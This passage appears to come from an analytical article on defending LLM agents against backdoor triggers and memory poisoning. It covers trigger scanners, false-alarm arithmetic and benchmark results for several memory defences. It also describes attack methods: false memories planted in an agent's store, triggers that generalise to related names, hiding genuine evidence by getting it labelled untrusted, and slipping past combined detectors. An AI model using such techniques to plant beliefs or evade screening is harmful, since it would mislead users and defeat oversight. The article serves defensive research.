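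Even a first-place ranking may do little to distinguish the trigger from other tokens. In a Qwen3 model trained to label harmful messages as safe after the trigger, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself, though a badly trained clean model might behave the same way.

To separate triggers from such tokens, they measured a quantity $\sigma_1$, which shows how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's weights and, for example, its tendency to refuse. For a candidate $c$, they computed

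$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}$$

If the quantity falls from 50 to 10, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the candidate bypasses the normal refusal process. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false candidates and almost no triggers. But the method's description gives a stricter limit of 0.70, so the limit needs testing on new models.

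Triggers based on meaning also work with related phrases that were not used in training. After training on names for one US president, a Llama model also responded to the names of two others, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who tried the names of prominent politicians could find this backdoor without guessing the exact name. A trigger about an obscure customer would be much harder to find, because the defender would first have to suspect that the trigger involved that customer.

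The look-up and Microsoft's scanner could be combined. Text leaked from the model could supply the multi-word candidates that the look-up lacks, and the $\rho$ test could then remove phrases that would manipulate almost any model. Nobody has tested this combination, and it would still work only if the model had memorised the trigger's wording. Hughes and colleagues also criticise Microsoft's scanner for assuming a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt. A combined scanner should therefore also try each candidate in the middle and at the end of a message, where an attacker could place a fluent phrase inconspicuously.

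## False alarms, costs and what detection rates mean in use

An agent that checks every query for triggers will mostly check harmless ones. Suppose it receives a million queries, 10 of which contain a trigger, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the detector catches 9.5 of the triggered queries. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, raising about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a thousand is real.

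If a share $\pi$ of queries carry a trigger, and the detector has true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

When attacks are this rare, the false positive rate $f$ matters far more than the true positive rate $t$. Raising $t$ to 100% would catch, on average, half an attack more and leave all 10,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, $f$ would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. PromptArmor, the best of the filters that Dash and colleagues tested, flagged 1% of harmless inputs.

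Reviewing 10,000 false alarms at one minute each would take about 167 hours. If the detector blocked queries automatically, it would turn away 10,000 customers to stop fewer than ten attacks. That would not be worthwhile to prevent a few fraudulent refunds, but a hospital might accept as many false alarms to protect patient records.

The shop can improve these odds by running the detector only on risky requests. Suppose the agent is about to pay without checking the order in 2,000 of the million cases, and nine of the ten attacks are among them. With the same error rates, the detector would catch 8.6 attacks and raise 20 false alarms, so about 30% of alarms would be real.

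### What a small test can rule out

If a detector's false positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent trials is $(1-f)^n$. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$f_{\text{upper}}=1-0.025^{1/n}$$

If a detector raises no false alarms in 1,000 trials, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 0.37%. Gowda reports the limit as 0.4% for MEMSAD's combined defence, which raised no false alarms. At a rate of 0.37%, a million harmless entries would produce 3,700 false alarms. Microsoft's scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but its false-alarm rate could be as high as 25%. To support a claimed rate of 1 false alarm in 100,000, a tester would need to check about 369,000 harmless items without one.

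Repeating a test on the same items adds little information about the false-alarm rate. In Bhowmik's study of memory defences, one detector blocked 9 of 2,250 harmless conversation turns, but these were the same three turns in each of three runs. Treating all 2,250 as independent gives an interval of 0.2% to 0.8% for the false-alarm rate, while counting 3 of 750 gives 0.1% to 1.2%.

The harmless items also have to resemble the text the detector will screen in use. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compared ten ways of screening text before it enters an agent's memory. The attacks were prompt injections without triggers. One set of harmless text consisted of ordinary instructions, and another, NotInject, of sentences containing words that often appear in attacks. The table shows five of the ten, including two versions of Aegis, the memory system that Karunanidhi's company makes.

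| Screening system | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Ordinary instructions flagged | NotInject sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 3.9% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, rules only | 14.4% | 62.0% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 3.5% |

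ProtectAI's detector flagged harmless text in NotInject eleven times as often as ordinary instructions. An assistant for a security team would see a lot of text like NotInject's. The paper's abstract reports that Aegis caught 83.2% of indirect injections and flagged 1.5% of NotInject, but those figures come from different versions, and the version that caught 83.2% flagged 3.5% of NotInject.

### What defences cost when nobody attacks

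Bhowmik measured the downsides of using four simple memory defences on harmless conversations. An agent read the first 150 turns of five long dialogues, stored what it learned in Mem0 and answered 255 questions. Bhowmik ran each condition three times and used the same language model for the agent and the defences.

Sanitisation blocks turns that match one of eight patterns, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. A provenance check blocks turns that don't come from the user. For anomaly detection, the model classifies each turn as suspicious or not. In the last defence, a reranker, the model assesses each retrieved memory and drops any it rates as untrustworthy.

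| Defence | Extra tokens | Harmless items blocked | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0% | None | +0.7 points |
| Provenance check | 0% | None | +0.8 points |
| Anomaly detection | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 points |
| Reranker | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged | +0.6 points |
| All four | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 points |

The provenance check could not have blocked anything, because the dialogues don't record where a turn came from. Accuracy on one dialogue still moved by 9 points when the check was on, which shows how much results vary by chance. Bhowmik therefore doesn't treat the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit. Blocking a single turn changes the memories the agent extracts afterwards, which can help or hurt.

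No defence measurably reduced accuracy, but the test could have missed a small loss. The 95% interval for the reranker runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how often the reranker withheld information. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, so dropping 2.2% of them affected 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 dropped memories found good reason to distrust only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, although dropping them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. In the refund shop, a defence could change a customer's outcome by removing a precedent without anyone noticing the removal.

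The first version of Bhowmik's study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. That version compared an undefended agent on one model with a defended agent on another, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. The study included no attacks, so it can't show how much protection any of these defences provides.

### False statements and trust labels

Karunanidhi also attacked Aegis with plain false statements, with no trigger or optimised wording. For each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, a language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer, such as 15 playlists instead of 20. The screening refused none of these 360 memories, which made up 1.2% of the store and cut the agent's accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

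A better screen of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because nothing in the text shows that the number is wrong. The planted refund case has the same problem, although the shop could check it against its order records.

Aegis has a second defence that ranks memories partly by the channel they came through. Leaving out terms that don't matter here, a memory $m$ gets the score

$$w_s\,\text{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m)$$

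where $\tau$ is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages. An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its similarity to the query is higher by more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the weights that Aegis shipped with, 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, this margin is 0.175. The false memories beat the genuine evidence by 0.32, so the defence did almost nothing. Weights of 0.45 and 0.35 raise the margin to 0.544.

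| What came from untrusted sources | Accuracy with no trust term | Shipped weights | Heavier trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The false memories and much harmless text | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| The genuine evidence, with no attack | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The 70.0% is inflated because none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer, so hiding it also removed distractions. In the last row, the heavier weight hid the evidence for every question. An attacker could hide genuine information from such a system by getting it marked as untrusted, without planting anything.

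The heavier weight might not stop an optimised trigger either. In the earlier example with angles, the triggered message at 100° had a similarity of 0.998 to the planted case and 0.50, 0.17 and −0.17 to the genuine ones. If only the genuine cases have a trusted label, the planted case scores 0.45 and the genuine ones 0.47, 0.32 and 0.17. The planted case drops from first place to second, but an agent that retrieves three cases still reads it. A larger store would contain more genuine cases that could outrank it.

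Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this. A limit of one case in three would still admit a single planted case. The labels also pose a problem for the shop, because nearly all its cases contain customers' words and would get the same label.

### A benchmark of hand-checked memory attacks

The *MemPoison* benchmark by Gao and colleagues compares more defences and includes attacks. In 353 cases the attack plants one false record, in 253 it splits a lie across several notes, and in 621 it plants a note that takes effect only on a certain occasion. None of the attacks uses an optimised trigger. The main tests also retrieve memories by counting shared words, so they can't measure how a defence would handle a trigger designed to move an embedding.

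The table gives the share of cases that produced the attacker's result, averaged over ten language models, and the accuracy when nobody attacked.

| Defence | All attacks | One false record | Split lie | Dormant note | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Ranking by source | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
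| Novelty filter | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
| Consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Source ranking, novelty filter and consistency check together | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The perplexity filter made attacks with one false record slightly more successful. It probably discarded genuine memories that would have contradicted the false record, because language models assign low probability to the web addresses and configuration settings in them.

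The accuracy column shows almost no loss from most of these defences, but it is a poor measure of false alarms. Gao and colleagues set adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of harmless memories in a separate sample, which means rejecting the other 15%. The consistency and novelty filters also admitted the background facts for each task without checking them, so they could not lower accuracy by rejecting those facts.

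In a separate control experiment, the agent needed a genuine update to answer correctly, but the defence rejected every update. Attacks succeeded only 3.7% of the time, which on its own would make the defence look excellent, but accuracy was 2.2%.

### Attacks on a memory already in use

Many attack studies start with an empty or artificial memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested the MINJA attack on a health-record agent that already had some genuine memories. The attacker tried to make the agent return one patient's data when asked about another. The attack used 50 synthetic instructions and no optimised trigger.

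With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1. Adding six genuine memories, two of them about the targeted patient, cut these rates to 6.7% and 0%. Retrieving more memories per query raised the rates again. With ten memories retrieved instead of three, and four planted instructions instead of two, they were 38% and 27%.

Sunil and colleagues infer that attacks would be very hard in a hospital with millions of records. That may be true of MINJA, but optimised triggers are designed to avoid competing with genuine entries. The health-record experiment also involved only one pair of patients, and its agent compared texts without an encoder, by counting the character changes needed to turn one into the other.

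The same study tested a defence that gives each new memory a trust score and stores only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, so no new memories were stored, harmful or useful. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with a perfect score, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Part of the score came from comparing the agent's answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital wouldn't have.

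In each run, the same model served as both the agent and its guard, so a text that manipulates the agent may also get past the guard. This is a general problem when defences share a weakness.

### When two detectors are better than one

Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of triggers and flag 1% of harmless queries. An operator can raise an alarm when either flags a query, which catches more attacks, or only when both do, which produces fewer false alarms. For the second rule, the false positive rate is

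$$f_{\text{both}}=f_A\times f_{B\mid A}$$

where $f_{B\mid A}$ is the chance that detector B flags a harmless query that A has already flagged. If their errors are independent, this chance is still 1%, and $f_{\text{both}}$ is 0.01%. If half of A's false alarms are also B's, it is 50%, and $f_{\text{both}}$ is 0.5%.

The table shows both rules applied to a million queries, including 10 attacks. "Half shared" means that each detector shares half of its misses and half of its false alarms with the other.

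| Errors | Alarm if either flags: attacks caught | False alarms | Alarm if both flag: attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6 | 19,900 | 6.4 | 100 |
| Half shared | 9.0 | 15,000 | 7.0 | 5,000 |
| Fully shared | 8.0 | 10,000 | 8.0 | 10,000 |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, requiring both to agree raises the share of alarms that are real from 0.08% with one detector to about 6%. It would then be practical for the shop to investigate each alarm by rerunning the request with and without the suspicious phrase. At 40 runs per alarm, this would take about 4,000 runs instead of 400,000. If half the errors are shared, most of the benefit is lost because only 0.14% of alarms are real.

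Gao and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether real defences fail independently. Used separately, the three defences they combined reduced the success rate of split lies to 44%, 39% and 33% of its original value. If the defences failed independently, the combination would reduce it to about 6% of its original value, which is a success rate of 2.9%. The measured rate was 11.6%, so the defences probably tend to miss the same cases. For single false records, independence predicts 4.2%, close to the measured 3.9%.

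Two perplexity filters would share many errors, because different language models assign low probability to much of the same text. A perplexity filter and an embedding detector use different evidence, but both could flag a refund request in an unusual language.

Requiring every detector to flag an input before raising an alarm also means that an attacker has to evade only one of them. Suppose an embedding detector catches 80% of fluent triggers and a perplexity filter catches 3%. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 2.4% of those triggers. A perplexity filter is therefore a poor way to confirm another detector's alarms about fluent triggers.
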